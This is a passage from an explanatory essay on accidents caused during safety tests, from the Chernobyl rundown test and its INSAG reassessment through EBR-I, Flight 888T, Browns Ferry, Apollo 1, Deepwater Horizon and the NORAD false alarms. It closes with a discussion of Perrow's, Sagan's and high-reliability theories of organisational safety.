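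The repairs also suggested that disobedient staff were not the only cause of the accident. Within about six weeks of the explosion, the authorities announced changes to all RBMKs, including 30 extra neutron absorbers in each core, a minimum ORM of 30 rods instead of 15, and a new upper stop that kept most rods at least 1.2 metres inside the core. Psychologists who had studied the Chernobyl workforce found the staff "no better, but no worse" than those at other Soviet plants.

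Shteynberg had worked with operators for years and had reason to sympathise with them. But his commission listed their violations and concluded that their errors had initiated the accident, while the design had made its consequences so severe. The heads of the design institute and the Kurchatov Institute also signed Abagyan's 1991 report, which listed the void coefficient, the slow shutdown system and that system's ability to add reactivity among the RBMK's drawbacks. These institutes had the most to lose from such findings, so their agreement is better evidence than anything Shteynberg could have said alone. Abagyan's group still maintained that the RBMK had been safe in the full range of accidents its designers had planned for, a claim Dyatlov thought too obviously false to need an answer.

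### The charges INSAG withdrew, and those it kept

INSAG published both Soviet reports with INSAG-7 and went back over its own case against the operators. It withdrew or softened these charges:

- **Running the reactor below 700 MW.** INSAG had relied on what Soviet experts told it in the week after the Vienna meeting. No such ban existed. The plant's procedures even instructed operators to reduce power to 200–300 MW after certain faults. The authorities introduced the 700 MW limit after the accident.
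- **Isolating the emergency cooling system.** The chief engineer had authorised this, though Shteynberg's commission still counted the complete disconnection as a breach of another section of the procedures.
- **Blocking the scram that followed the loss of both turbines.** The procedures required this at low power.
- **Disabling the protection against low water in the steam drums.** The operators had left it on, at the wrong setting.
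- **Running eight pumps.** No document prohibited it.

INSAG still found that the operators had let the operating reactivity margin fall below its minimum, and considered this more serious than it had in 1986. Nearly all the control rods were at the top of the core, so their absorbing sections had to travel too far before they could reduce reactivity much. The shutdown would therefore have been impaired even without the rods' graphite flaw.

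INSAG wrote that when the staff changed the test, they should have followed a process, prepared in advance, for evaluating any such change. It called their failure to do so the most reprehensible of their actions. It also thought that both the staff and the written procedures treated the disabling of protective systems too lightly.

It is more accurate to say that INSAG spread the blame than moved it. INSAG said explicitly that it was not retracting INSAG-1, and it applied the word "reprehensible" to the designers as well, because they had long known about the flaw in the control rods and had not corrected it.

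Dyatlov found this unacceptable. Writing in Nuclear Engineering International in 1995, he accused INSAG of sticking to its first report and of convicting people under documents its members had never seen. He asked how operators could have made up for design errors nobody had told them about. The RBMK documentation did not warn operators that a low ORM made a scram dangerous, as an earlier article in the same magazine had pointed out.

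Dyatlov accepted some fault over the ORM. The rules required at least 15 rods and the reactor had about eight, so he said the operators had seven rods "on their conscience". He estimated that the missing seven had added only 0.14 percentage points to the reactivity available from steam, when the reactor already had 2.5 to 3. His estimate covers only the effect on the void coefficient. The missing rods mattered much more than that, because without them the scram was dangerous rather than just feeble.

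His complaint about withheld facts is justified and excuses a good deal, but it is a less convincing defence of changing the test. The operators could notice, without knowing about the graphite, that the reactor was not behaving as planned and that nobody had examined the new conditions.

INSAG's best-known contribution to the argument was the phrase "safety culture", which it coined in INSAG-1 for the safety regime that ought to prevail at a nuclear plant. That report concentrated on the immediate events and included little about regulation or the wider system. In a 1991 report devoted to the idea, INSAG traced safety culture back to a country's laws, and in INSAG-7 it found the Soviet Union's designers, manufacturers and regulators as deficient in it as the operators. Shteynberg's commission went further and said that the operators' ignorance of the reactor's dangers reflected less on them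 than on the designers and the organisation that ran the plant. The broader meaning of safety culture is fairer to the operators but vaguer, because a finding that everyone lacked it does not identify who should have redesigned the control rods.

### The warnings before 1986

The first serious warning came on 30 November 1975, when an accident at Unit 1 of the Leningrad plant, the first RBMK, destroyed a fuel channel and released radioactive material. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect in the channel. Shteynberg's commission found this unconvincing, because the ministry's own experts had called in 1976 for work on the void coefficient and the speed of the shutdown system. According to Dyatlov's 1995 article, the experts recommended reducing the coefficient, redesigning the rods and installing a faster shutdown system.

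After the Leningrad accident, the authorities added limits on the ORM to the operating regulations. This rule addressed a real danger, since the operators at Leningrad had also been running with a margin well below 15 rods. But nobody explained to the people in charge of other RBMKs what had really happened. Years later, representatives of the reactor's scientific manager admitted that this had been a mistake of principle. They said that long experience with military reactors had led them to believe that correct instructions were enough to guarantee safety.

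In 1980, a study by the designers' institute found that a lower ORM made the void coefficient more positive. Dyatlov supposed that the designers had not known this, and asked how the operators could then have known. The study suggests that the designers did know.

Start-up tests then revealed the fault in the rods. In November and December 1983, engineers starting up Unit 1 at Ignalina, in Lithuania, found that inserting the rods could add reactivity. INSAG mentions only Ignalina in its own text, but Shteynberg's commission reported that engineers also found the effect while starting up Chernobyl's Unit 4, the reactor that exploded almost two and a half years later.

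The people who ran the start-ups reported the problem and suggested limiting how far operators could raise the rods, redesigning the rods to remove the column of water beneath them, and cooling the rod channels with only a thin film of water. On 23 December 1983, the Kurchatov Institute warned in a letter that a scram might add reactivity if power had dropped to half, as it would after the loss of one turbine. The institute thought a more thorough analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations.

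In February 1984, the design institute told the plants that it intended to allow no more than 150 fully raised rods, with the rest at least half a metre inside the core. Nobody wrote this limit into the operating procedures. It would not have been enough anyway, because the commission calculated that it would have permitted an ORM of only three to five rods, less than the reactor had on the night of the explosion. The rods needed to be redesigned. Dyatlov wrote that a new design was ready by December 1984, but Unit 4 still had its original rods in 1986.

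INSAG attributed the inaction to many people's belief that the dangerous conditions would never arise. The commission thought the designers knew of the defects but had never calculated how bad the consequences could be. Both explanations are more charitable than alleging a deliberate cover-up, and they fit the half-measures of 1984, when the designers warned the plants but did not follow up.

It is too simple to conclude from this history that safety tests caused the disaster. The start-up tests had given the industry the information it needed, with no recorded harm to anyone. The commission believed that the Kurchatov Institute's proposals, which included redesigning the control rods and limiting how many of them operators could fully withdraw, might have prevented the accident.

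### Was it an electrical test?

The rundown test was treated as electrical work, so the plant could check it without outside review. Shteynberg's commission thought it should have been treated as a complex test of the whole unit and approved by the plant's general designer, the reactor's chief design engineer, the Kurchatov Institute and the regulator. The national safety regulations did not require these approvals.

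Abagyan's group agreed that the test was not purely electrical, but it also cited the plant's own operating procedures, which make the managers look worse. The procedures required them to clear certain work with the designers, including programmes for devices that the reactor's design did not cover, and to refer any change that could affect nuclear safety to the regulator. For the test, the staff had installed a special button to simulate a major accident and had altered the power supply to the main pumps. It is arguable whether these changes needed outside approval, because running pumps from a slowing turbine was part of the original design. Abagyan's group did not say outright that the managers had broken the procedures, but on a strict reading they had, and Shteynberg's commission judged them too leniently.

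Outside approval might not have prevented the accident. The designers already knew about these tests, since they had proposed the turbine rundown and the general designer's representatives had taken part in the 1982 attempt. Nobody had analysed an RBMK at low power, so reviewers could easily have accepted a plan to run the test at 700 MW. The regulator was not a strong check either. It had approved Unit 4's safety report in 1975, and until 1984 it was part of the ministry responsible for the reactor's design.

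Still, INSAG believed that independent analysis and formal approval of changes to the design and procedures "would have gone a long way towards averting the accident". One reason to agree is that a review would have shown the plan to people who knew about the rods, and one of them might have asked how many would still be in the core when the operators shut the reactor down. A requirement to seek approval for changes would also have given the night shift a reason to stop when the power fell.

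### Who were "the testers"?

Dyatlov, the shift's operators and Metlenko's electrical engineers ran the test without knowing that a scram could raise the reactor's power. The design institute and the Kurchatov Institute did know. They and the regulator were the obvious bodies to review the test plan, but nobody sent it to them.

This makes it hard to apply the competence claim to "the testers" as a group. The operators controlled the power level and could have abandoned the test, so it is fair to judge them on those decisions. But they could not have corrected the rods or allowed for a defect that their instructions did not mention. The designers had the knowledge and the authority to correct the rods, and their failure to do so for more than two years was at least as serious as anything the operators did on the night of the accident.

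The claim about honesty fits the people who ran tests even less well. The engineers at the 1983 start-ups found a danger and reported it. The organisations responsible for the reactor did not warn the operators about it, and the Soviet account of 1986 left it out. Foreign experts who had only that account largely accepted it. The correction depended on analysts who tried to reproduce the explosion themselves and on a regulator that obtained the original records after the designers had refused to provide them.

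## What other serious accidents have happened during tests?

Chernobyl is the best-known accident during a safety test, but people have died in others. Some tests pushed a machine into a dangerous condition. In other cases the testing method itself did the damage, or the test showed clear signs of danger and the people running it explained them away.

Seven cases from nuclear power, aviation, shipping, spaceflight and oil drilling illustrate these differences. They cannot show how often tests fail, because they were chosen to illustrate kinds of failure and because investigators write reports about tests that go wrong, while the far larger number that end without incident leave little record.

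### Tests that put a machine into an unusual state

The first unintended meltdown in American nuclear history happened on 29 November 1955, during an experiment at Experimental Breeder Reactor No. 1 (EBR-I) in Idaho. Argonne National Laboratory ran the small research reactor for the government to study breeders, which make new fuel as they operate. Liquid metal cooled its core, which was about the size of a football.

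Argonne fitted its EBR-I reactor with a second core in 1954. The staff then noticed that reactivity rose more than before as the core warmed up, and they began a series of runs to find out why, according to Kittel, Novick and Buchanan's *The EBR-I Meltdown*. Argonne was designing a larger breeder, and if a reactor gains power as it heats, its power can rise out of control.

According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Imagining the Worst*, a chapter in a history of the site, Argonne's director, Walter Zinn, wanted to see whether the fuel would lose reactivity at 500°C. To get it that hot, he had to stop the coolant flow. He also disconnected the mechanisms that would have triggered an emergency shutdown before the reactor reached the test temperature. He knew that the core could melt unless the shutdown came at exactly the right moment, and he warned the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the agency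 in charge.

The operator was to shut the reactor down when its power reached 1,500 kilowatts or began doubling every second. At that moment an assistant misunderstood the instruction and used a slow control rod instead of a fast one. The operator reached over and pressed the right button, but the mistake had delayed the shutdown by two seconds, and 40 to 50 percent of the core melted. About fifteen minutes later, radiation alarms sounded and everyone left the building. Nobody received a significant dose. The sensors meant to track the fuel's temperature had failed, so the run did not produce the measurement Zinn wanted.

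The assistant made an ordinary mistake, and the plan left almost no time to correct it. But Zinn had understood the danger and reported it, and the damage stayed inside the building. In that respect, the EBR-I accident resembles a crash test that did more damage than the engineers intended.

Argonne itself investigated the accident. Its analysts took the core apart and found that the fuel elements, clamped at both ends, had bent towards the hotter side and brought too much uranium close together. In 1957 the laboratory installed a core that held the fuel rigid, and it kept experimenting with EBR-I until 1964. It also built a reactor called TREAT, in which it melted fuel on purpose to learn how a breeder would behave in a meltdown.

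AEC headquarters decided not to tell the public about the accident, but the story leaked in April 1956, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Proving the Principle*. The editor of the trade magazine *Nucleonics* warned the agency that with so much secrecy "public confidence in it will surely be undermined".

Unlike Zinn, the pilots of XL Airways Germany Flight 888T did not know what condition their aircraft was in. On 27 November 2008 they were flying an Airbus A320 near Perpignan, on the French Mediterranean coast, to check its systems before the airline returned it to its owner, Air New Zealand, at the end of a lease. One of these systems was the protection against stalling. A wing stalls, and loses much of its lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle. Vanes on the outside of an A320 measure this angle, called the angle of attack, and the flight computers normally intervene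 before it becomes dangerous. Pilots check the protection by slowing the aircraft until the computers intervene.

On this aircraft they could not, because water had got into the housings of two of the three vanes. SKYbrary's *A320, vicinity Perpignan France, 2008*, an entry in an online aviation safety reference, summarises the inquiry by the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau. Workers had rinsed the aircraft three days earlier without covering the housings. At 32,000 feet the water froze, and both vanes stuck at the angle normal for cruising. From then on, those two vanes gave the computers the same normal reading however steeply the wing met the air.

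The Flight Safety Foundation, which promotes aviation safety, gives the fullest account of what the crew did. They had taken their list of checks from Airbus's manual for its own acceptance flights, which require a qualified test pilot and a test engineer. The manual sets a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet for the low-speed check. Before the check, the engineer must brief the pilots on the speeds at which the protection should act, and the crew must decide how to stop the check if it doesn't.

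The flight had gone off plan early on. An air traffic controller, who suspected a "disguised test flight", refused to let the crew manoeuvre among ordinary traffic, and they began to improvise. On the way back to Perpignan, the captain said they would postpone the low-speed check or drop it, but he changed his mind after the aircraft came out of cloud.

They began the check while descending through 4,080 feet. The captain asked the Air New Zealand pilot for the speeds, who told him to keep slowing until the automatic thrust came on. As the aircraft slowed, the automatic trim moved the horizontal stabiliser in the tail to its full nose-up position. At 99 knots the one working vane set off a stall warning. The captain applied full power and pushed the nose down, but the automatic trim then disengaged, and nobody turned the manual wheel that could have moved the stabiliser back. The aircraft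 hit the sea 62 seconds after the first warning.

All seven people on board died. BEA's *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation* identifies them as the two XL Airways pilots, a pilot and three engineers from Air New Zealand, and an engineer from New Zealand's aviation authority.

The BEA attributed the accident to an improvised demonstration by a crew who did not know that the vanes had stuck and who ignored the speeds in their programme. It also criticised the low altitude, the unprotected vanes and the lack of rules for such flights. It noted that the crew used a programme written for test pilots and so made checks without knowing their purpose. A check of a protective device has to allow for the device not working, but this crew relied on it to end the manoeuvre.

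Less than seven weeks later, the crew of a Boeing 737 briefly lost control on a similar check flight near Norwich, in England. The British and French investigators recommended written procedures and suitably trained crews, but did not ask airlines to give up check flights. *Maintenance check flights* (2017), an opinion by the European aviation regulator EASA, turned these recommendations into draft rules. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/1384* (2019) put them into law more than ten years after the two accidents, citing Perpignan as a reason.

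The strictest rules apply to "Level A" flights. SKYbrary's *Maintenance Check Flight (MCF)* (2024) explains that these include flights needed to prove that a backup system or other safety device works. Britain has kept the requirements since leaving the EU. Under the CAA's *SPO.SPEC.MCF.115 Flight crew requirements for a 'Level A' maintenance check flight*, the captain of a complex aircraft needs special training, a recent flight of the same kind and at least 1,000 flight hours, normally including 50 on the aircraft type. The captain of Flight 888T had more than 12,700 hours, over 7,000 of them on this type or its close relatives. He had enough hours to meet these rules, but the training requirement would have kept him off the flight.

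Some of those EASA consulted wanted the rules to cover flights that transfer an aircraft at the end of a lease, but EASA left these to separate work on non-commercial flying. A flight made only because a lease requires it may therefore fall outside the rules, even though the loss of Flight 888T prompted them.

Chernobyl is similar to both accidents, but closer to Flight 888T. The reactor operators and the pilots both got into a dangerous state by improvising, then relied on a protection system with a defect they did not know about.

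### When the means of testing does the damage

On 22 March 1975, workers at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama were using a candle to look for air leaks. They had opened a seal to run more cables through the wall between a room full of cables and the Unit 1 reactor building, and were checking a temporary seal before putting in the permanent one. According to *Cable Fire at Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant* (1975), a bulletin from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the plant kept the air pressure slightly higher in the cable room, so air would flow through any gap and bend a flame held near it. The flame set the temporary seal alight, and the fire spread along the cables through the wall.

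The cables controlled the reactor's safety systems, including systems meant to back one another up. According to the NRC, the damage disabled many of the systems that operators rely on to shut a reactor down. The fire burned for more than seven hours because the people in charge believed that water on electrical cables would cause faults worse than the fire. The fire went out when they used water.

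Using a candle was a bad choice, but it was easy to fix because a worker can find a draught without a flame. The NRC told other plants to review how flammable their seals were and how they controlled ignition sources used for leak testing, and to report within 20 days, but it did not tell them to stop testing seals.

The weakness the fire exposed was harder to correct. One small fire had damaged a system and its backup together, and any other source of ignition might have done the same. The NRC appointed a review group, which set out to draw lessons for other plants in *Recommendations Related to Browns Ferry Fire* (Collins, Levine and colleagues, 1976). Using the group's recommendations, NRC staff later considered a proposed rule that would set minimum fire protection for operating plants and bar any that missed a November 1980 deadline from starting up again. The commission issued its fire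 protection regulation that month.

Lifeboat drills have killed people, and the danger is hard to remove. The drills give a crew practice, but they also test whether the boat and its winch will work in an emergency and whether the crew can operate them. This normally requires hanging a heavy boat over the side of a ship, and for many years it was done with people in the boat.

The UK Marine Accident Investigation Branch's *Review of Lifeboat and Launching Systems' Accidents* (2001) found that accidents with lifeboats and their launching systems had killed 12 professional seafarers in ten years. It gave the number of injured as 87, although the subtotals in its annex add up to 80. According to the Branch, all these accidents happened during exercises or testing, with experienced and qualified people doing or supervising the work. At least three of the deaths happened during equipment tests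 rather than drills. In the same ten years, the Branch received no reports of anyone using a lifeboat to leave a ship in an emergency.

MAIB put the 12 deaths at 16 percent of all deaths on merchant ships. The correct figure is 14 percent, because there were 85 deaths in total and MAIB appears to have divided by only the 73 from other causes. As many seafarers died in lifeboat accidents as from falling overboard or from entering confined spaces, the two deadliest of the other causes.

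Hooks accounted for seven of the deaths, six of them in a single accident. For safety, international rules required ships built after July 1986 to have hooks that could release a lifeboat even while its weight was hanging from them. Manufacturers met this requirement with complicated mechanisms that many crews did not understand. After a drill, the crew had to reset the hook as they recovered the boat. If they did not close it completely, it could still hold, but the boat's weight could force it open more easily, and it might let go at any time before the boat next reached the water, including during the next drill.

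Crews have also bypassed safety devices to finish a job. One person died during a lifeboat drill on the container ship Nicolai Maersk in Auckland in February 2001. The winch motor kept cutting out as the crew tried to stow a boat. *Container vessel "Nicolai Maersk", fatality during lifeboat drill, Auckland, 13 February 2001*, a report by New Zealand's transport accident investigators (TAIC), describes how the crew worked the motor's switch by hand, which bypassed the devices that should have stopped the winch at the end of its travel.

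MAIB blamed complicated designs, poor manuals, and inadequate training and maintenance. Its only recommendation was that the International Maritime Organization (IMO) study whether ships still needed lifeboats, now that a ship in trouble could call for help automatically. If they did, the IMO should work out requirements for systems that people could safely use in training. MAIB also worried that frightened crews would avoid drills and lose the skills they would need in an emergency. It added that captains sensibly hold drills in good weather, so nobody knows how the boats and crews would perform in bad weather.

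An industry survey in 2000 largely repeated recommendations from six years earlier, according to the Nautical Institute, a professional body for mariners. Britain's maritime regulator commissioned a further study from the consultants Burness Corlett - Three Quays (2006) on how to prevent lifeboat accidents. In the same year, an amendment to the international rules took effect that allowed crews to lower a boat empty during a drill and board it in the water. In 2011 the IMO required shipowners to modify or replace unsafe hooks. Even so, in February 2013 five crew members of the cruise ship Thomson Majesty died at La Palma, in the Canary Islands, when a wire supporting a lifeboat broke during a drill.

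### A test that nobody classed as dangerous

On 27 January 1967, NASA rehearsed the countdown for Apollo 1, the first crewed Apollo mission. This "plugs-out" test was meant to show whether the spacecraft would run on its own power after technicians disconnected it from the ground supply. The planners thought the test was safe by the usual criteria, because the rocket held no fuel and the explosive devices were inactive.

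Three astronauts, Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee, were sealed inside the cabin. NASA had filled it with pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure, so it held about five times as much oxygen as the same volume of ordinary air. Materials that only smoulder in air burn fiercely in such conditions, and the cabin contained a lot of nylon and Velcro. In orbit the oxygen would have been at about a third of this pressure, so it made fire a greater danger in this rehearsal than it would have been in flight.

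A fire broke out in the early evening and burst the cabin's wall within about 20 seconds. The astronauts could not get out because the inner hatch opened inwards and the pressure of the hot gas held it shut. Even under good conditions, opening the hatches took at least 90 seconds. Rescuers took about five minutes to open them, and by then all three men had died from breathing toxic gases.

NASA appointed a review board, most of whose members worked for the agency. The board never identified the source of ignition with certainty, but thought an electrical arc was the most likely one. It found that the organisations responsible had failed to recognise the test as hazardous, and so had made no plans for a fire inside the cabin. No fire, rescue or medical teams were standing by. Misclassifying the test therefore allowed it to go ahead and left the crew without precautions that might have saved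 them.

NASA had used pure oxygen on the ground throughout Mercury and Gemini, its two earlier crewed programmes, without a fatal spacecraft fire, which probably made the practice look safer than it was. After the accident, the agency fitted a hatch that opened outwards in seconds, removed most of the flammable material, and added nitrogen to the cabin's air for launch. It set fire to full-scale mock-ups to test the changes, as the board had recommended. Congress created an outside panel to advise NASA on safety. Astronauts first flew an Apollo spacecraft in October 1968.

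The Chernobyl test fits here as well, since the plant treated it as electrical work and so did not send it for outside review.

### A defect found on the test stand

On 20 April 2019, a Crew Dragon capsule exploded on a test stand at Cape Canaveral in Florida. SpaceX had built the capsule to carry NASA's astronauts to the International Space Station, and it had flown there without a crew the month before. The company was testing the eight engines meant to pull the capsule clear of a failing rocket. The capsule exploded about a tenth of a second before the engines were due to fire. It was destroyed, but nobody was hurt because the staff had kept well away.

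SpaceX led the investigation, and NASA took part. The company announced in July that a leaking part had let liquid oxidiser, the chemical that makes the fuel burn, into tubes meant for helium. When the escape system pressurised, the helium drove this liquid into a titanium valve at high speed, and the valve broke and ignited. Engineers had used titanium with this oxidiser for decades and had not expected the metal to burn this way.

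SpaceX replaced the valves with discs that seal the line completely until high pressure bursts them. It then tested the escape system again, including on a rocket in flight in January 2020, and the first astronauts flew that May.

In one sense the test caused the explosion, since the system pressurised only because SpaceX was about to fire the engines. But on a real mission it would have pressurised in the same way when the astronauts needed to escape, and without the test the defect might have stayed hidden until then. SpaceX, which had the most to lose, provided most of the public explanation, although NASA had its own engineers on the investigation and its own astronauts waiting to fly.

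### A test result that people explained away

Exactly nine years before the Crew Dragon explosion, the crew of the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, in the Gulf of Mexico, ran a test that gave a correct result. They had finished an oil well for BP and were preparing to leave it temporarily closed. Cement at the bottom was supposed to keep oil and gas out. To check the cement, they used a negative-pressure test, which involves lowering the pressure inside the well below that of the surrounding rock. If the pressure then rises or fluid flows out of the well, something is leaking in.

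The crew reduced the pressure in the drill pipe to zero several times, and each time it rose again, finally to about 1,400 pounds per square inch. They then tried a second, narrower pipe connected to the same well and saw no flow from it for half an hour. The two readings contradicted each other, and someone suggested that heavy drilling fluid higher up was pressing on a rubber seal and creating a false reading in the drill pipe. The supervisors from BP and from Transocean, which owned the rig, accepted this "bladder effect" and declared the test a success.

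The crew then replaced the heavy fluid, whose weight was holding back the oil and gas, with seawater. Less than two hours later, gas reached the rig and exploded. Eleven people died, and oil flowed into the sea for almost three months.

A commission appointed by President Obama reported in January 2011 that the test had clearly shown that the cement was leaking. It rejected the bladder effect as an explanation. It found that government rules had not required the test, that the industry had no standard procedure for it, and that neither BP nor Transocean had trained staff to interpret it. The commission traced the blowout to management failures at those two companies and at Halliburton, which had supplied the cement.

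The leak existed before the test, and the crew would very probably have removed the heavy fluid even without testing, so the accident does not support the danger claim. It is better evidence that a test protects people only if the testers decide beforehand what counts as failure. US regulators adopted that principle in October 2010, when they made the test compulsory for such wells and required companies to submit their procedure and success criteria in advance.

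### Less testing, different testing or different testers?

| Accident | Less testing? | Different testing? | Different testers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBR-I | No, experiments continued | Rigid fuel, and a new reactor for deliberate meltdowns | No |
| Flight 888T | No | Written programmes and procedures | Yes, specially trained captains |
| Browns Ferry | No | Control of flames used in leak tests | No |
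| Lifeboat drills | Only if ships gave up lifeboats | Simpler equipment, and later empty boats | No, but better training |
| Apollo 1 | No | Tighter safety control, rescue plans and fire trials | No, but an outside advisory panel |
| Crew Dragon | No | Further tests with new parts | No |
| Deepwater Horizon | No, the test became compulsory | Procedure and criteria set in advance | No, but a reorganised regulator |

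None of the investigators concluded that the industry should simply test less. MAIB came closest when it questioned the need for lifeboats, since crews would have no reason to practise with them if ships no longer carried them.

This agreement is weaker evidence for testing than it looks. Most of the investigators had to explain a single accident, in fields that take testing for granted, and they rarely asked whether the test had been worth its risk. MAIB did ask a similar question, because it was looking at ten years of deaths and no rescues.

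Demands for different testers were also rare, and they responded to doubts about competence. European regulators wanted captains who knew how to conduct check flights, but let the airlines choose them. Oil companies likewise still test their own wells, and NASA and SpaceX still test their own spacecraft. The clearest failure of honesty in the seven cases was the AEC's silence about EBR-I, and the objection came from a magazine editor.

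## How do accident researchers explain harm caused by safety work?

Investigators of those accidents usually had to explain a single failure. Sociologists and political scientists have compared many hazardous technologies, and they disagree about whether skilled, careful people can keep safety measures from causing harm.

### Safeguards as a source of accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the most pessimistic answer, which he developed after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some technologies will have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them, because they combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. *Beyond Normal Accidents*, a later paper on the theory, defines interactive complexity as the potential for parts to affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand.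 Tight coupling means that the parts depend closely on one another, with little slack, so a problem spreads before anyone understands it.

In such a system, a disaster can start with trivial faults, such as a stuck valve or a failed warning light, that usually have no consequences. Any particular combination of faults that could wreck the plant may have a one-in-a-billion chance of happening, but so many combinations are possible that one will probably happen eventually. Perrow called the result a "normal" accident, by which he meant inevitable, not common. The sociologist John Downer notes in *On Ignorance and Apocalypse* (2019) that Perrow thought only a small minority of accidents were of this kind.

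Perrow's theory applies to safety work because every backup pump or extra alarm is one more part that can fail or interact with the rest. The publisher's description of his book cites Chernobyl, where tests of a safety system "helped produce the meltdown". Chernobyl fits the theory only in part. Low power, xenon, extra pumps and withdrawn rods combined in a way the operators didn't understand, and the final surge took seconds. But engineers had found the dangerous effect of the rods in 1983, so people in the industry could have foreseen the most important interaction.

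If Perrow is right, an accident during a test is weak evidence that the testers are incompetent, since even excellent testers would have one sooner or later. His theory is also a reason to doubt any tester who claims to have thought of everything.

The political scientist Scott Sagan applied Perrow's theory to American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He added politics to the theory, arguing that in any large organisation some people care more about output, their unit's size or their own careers than about safety, and that this limits what the organisation learns from its mistakes. He summarised the argument in a chapter of *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, his debate with Kenneth Waltz.

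One of his examples is a safeguard at Thule, in Greenland, where the United States had radars to detect Soviet missiles. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, worried that if the radar link went dead, it wouldn't know whether a cable had broken or a war had started. NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, put sensors at the base to detect a nuclear explosion. SAC wanted its own confirmation, so it kept a B-52 bomber circling overhead.

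On 21 January 1968 the bomber on this duty caught fire. The crew baled out, and the aircraft crashed on the ice seven miles from the base with nuclear weapons on board. According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, a disarmament group whose list of such mishaps relies largely on Sagan's book, the conventional explosives in the weapons detonated without causing a nuclear explosion. If they had caused one, the sensors would have reported it as SAC lost contact with both the bomber and the radar station. SAC expected to see the same signs in a Soviet attack, but the aircraft it had sent to prevent a misunderstanding would have caused them.

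### False warnings from tests

Tests of the warning system caused several false alarms. On the morning of 28 October 1962, the last day of the Cuban missile crisis, operators at a radar station in Moorestown, New Jersey, were running a test tape that simulated a missile launch from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon. The operators became confused and told NORAD that a missile would land 18 miles west of Tampa, Florida, at 9:02. NORAD learned that the warning was false when 9:02 passed without an explosion.

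Data from other radars should have revealed Moorestown's error, but those radars were not operating. The facility that normally told the station about passing satellites was doing other work during the crisis.

In a scheduled test two days earlier, SAC had fired an unarmed missile over the Pacific from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. It had just put nuclear warheads on the nine other test missiles there. Nobody responsible seems to have considered that Soviet intelligence might notice the warheads and then mistake the launch for an attack. Sagan found that the military changed none of the relevant procedures after either event. But after another test that week, in which a missile fired from Florida briefly worried the operators at Moorestown, radar stations were supposed to receive advance notice of launches, according to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation.

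On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon falsely showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, though the president was not aboard. NORAD had been testing software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live warning display. According to the U.S. Space Force, the test was supposed to use an offline backup system. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. The press reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape, which the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls a distortion.

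This time the other sensors were working. Within a minute, officers noticed that satellites had detected no launches and that radars had detected none of the 200 or more submarine missiles on NORAD's display. They ruled the alarm false in less than six minutes. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained this to President Carter in a memorandum included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). Brown assured Carter that it could not happen again, because NORAD had forbidden staff to connect the test computer to the main system without coordinating with everyone concerned and warning them.

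Test data was treated as real twice more within four months, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes both cases. On 5 March, a computer at a radar site not yet in service processed a simulated missile as real. The next day, an operator in Australia set a switch wrongly during another test. For that second test, staff had notified all users 72 hours ahead, turned on warning lights and kept a telephone line open. The test data still entered the live system, but because of these precautions the people watching knew what it was, and no forces reacted.

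On 3 June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip at NORAD produced false warnings that submarines had launched missiles. The design of a routine test made this possible. NORAD checked its communication lines by sending other command posts attack warnings with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip replaced some of the zeros with other digits. Strategic Air Command bomber crews started their engines. NORAD kept the system running to find the fault, and on 6 June the system produced another false warning, to which Strategic Air Command again responded.

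In *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), the US General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, judged the November and June alarms preventable. NORAD had replaced the blank warnings with ordinary test messages and built a $16 million test centre separate from the live system. It had wanted an isolated computer for testing before the 1979 alarm, but according to documents the National Security Archive published, it could not get the money.

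These cases support Sagan's addition to the theory better than they support Perrow's original version. The warning system was complex, with 84 computers and more than ten million software instructions, but NORAD's staff had foreseen the danger of testing on live equipment, and the organisation had not paid to remove it. The cases do not count against backups in general, since independent sensors exposed the 1979 error almost at once, and without them in 1962 NORAD had to wait to see whether there was an explosion.

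### Can an organisation make itself reliable?

A group of researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, instead studied how some organisations run hazardous systems for years with few serious accidents. They looked at aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station. Their work, along with that of the organisational psychologist Karl Weick, became known as high-reliability theory.

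The theory's conditions cover how people work as well as their equipment. Leaders have to value safety and pay for it. Backup machines and staff have to cover for failures. Staff need constant training and shared priorities so that those closest to a problem can act without waiting for orders. On an aircraft carrier, for example, even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck can stop flight operations if they see a danger. The organisation must also learn from its mistakes, but Weick argued that nobody can learn by trial and error when one error may be a catastrophe. Such organisations therefore rely on simulations and on stories about past close calls.

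For Weick, a test can provide experience that would be too dangerous to gain in real operation. Before trusting a tester, outsiders can also draw on high-reliability theory and ask whether junior staff may stop a test and what happens to people who report their own mistakes.

Sagan reduced the approach to three strategies and objected to each. Adding backups makes a system harder to understand and can hide a fault that disables them all at once. In November 1961, SAC lost contact with NORAD and all three of its early-warning radar sites, although the links ran over several supposedly independent routes. Every route passed through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated. SAC alerted its bases across the country, and bomber crews started their engines.

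The second strategy, learning from mistakes, suffers because leaders have an incentive to blame the operators. Blaming operators protects the leaders, and firing someone is usually cheaper than changing a dangerous procedure. Operators know this, so they keep quiet about mistakes. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana rigged their missiles so that they could launch them independently, a serious violation of the safety rules. Someone then altered the evidence, so higher authorities did not find out.

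Sagan's third objection applies to a strong internal culture, including the "safety culture" that INSAG recommended after Chernobyl. Disciplined, loyal staff may follow safety rules closely, but they may also care too much about the organisation's reputation, dismiss critics and cover up failures.

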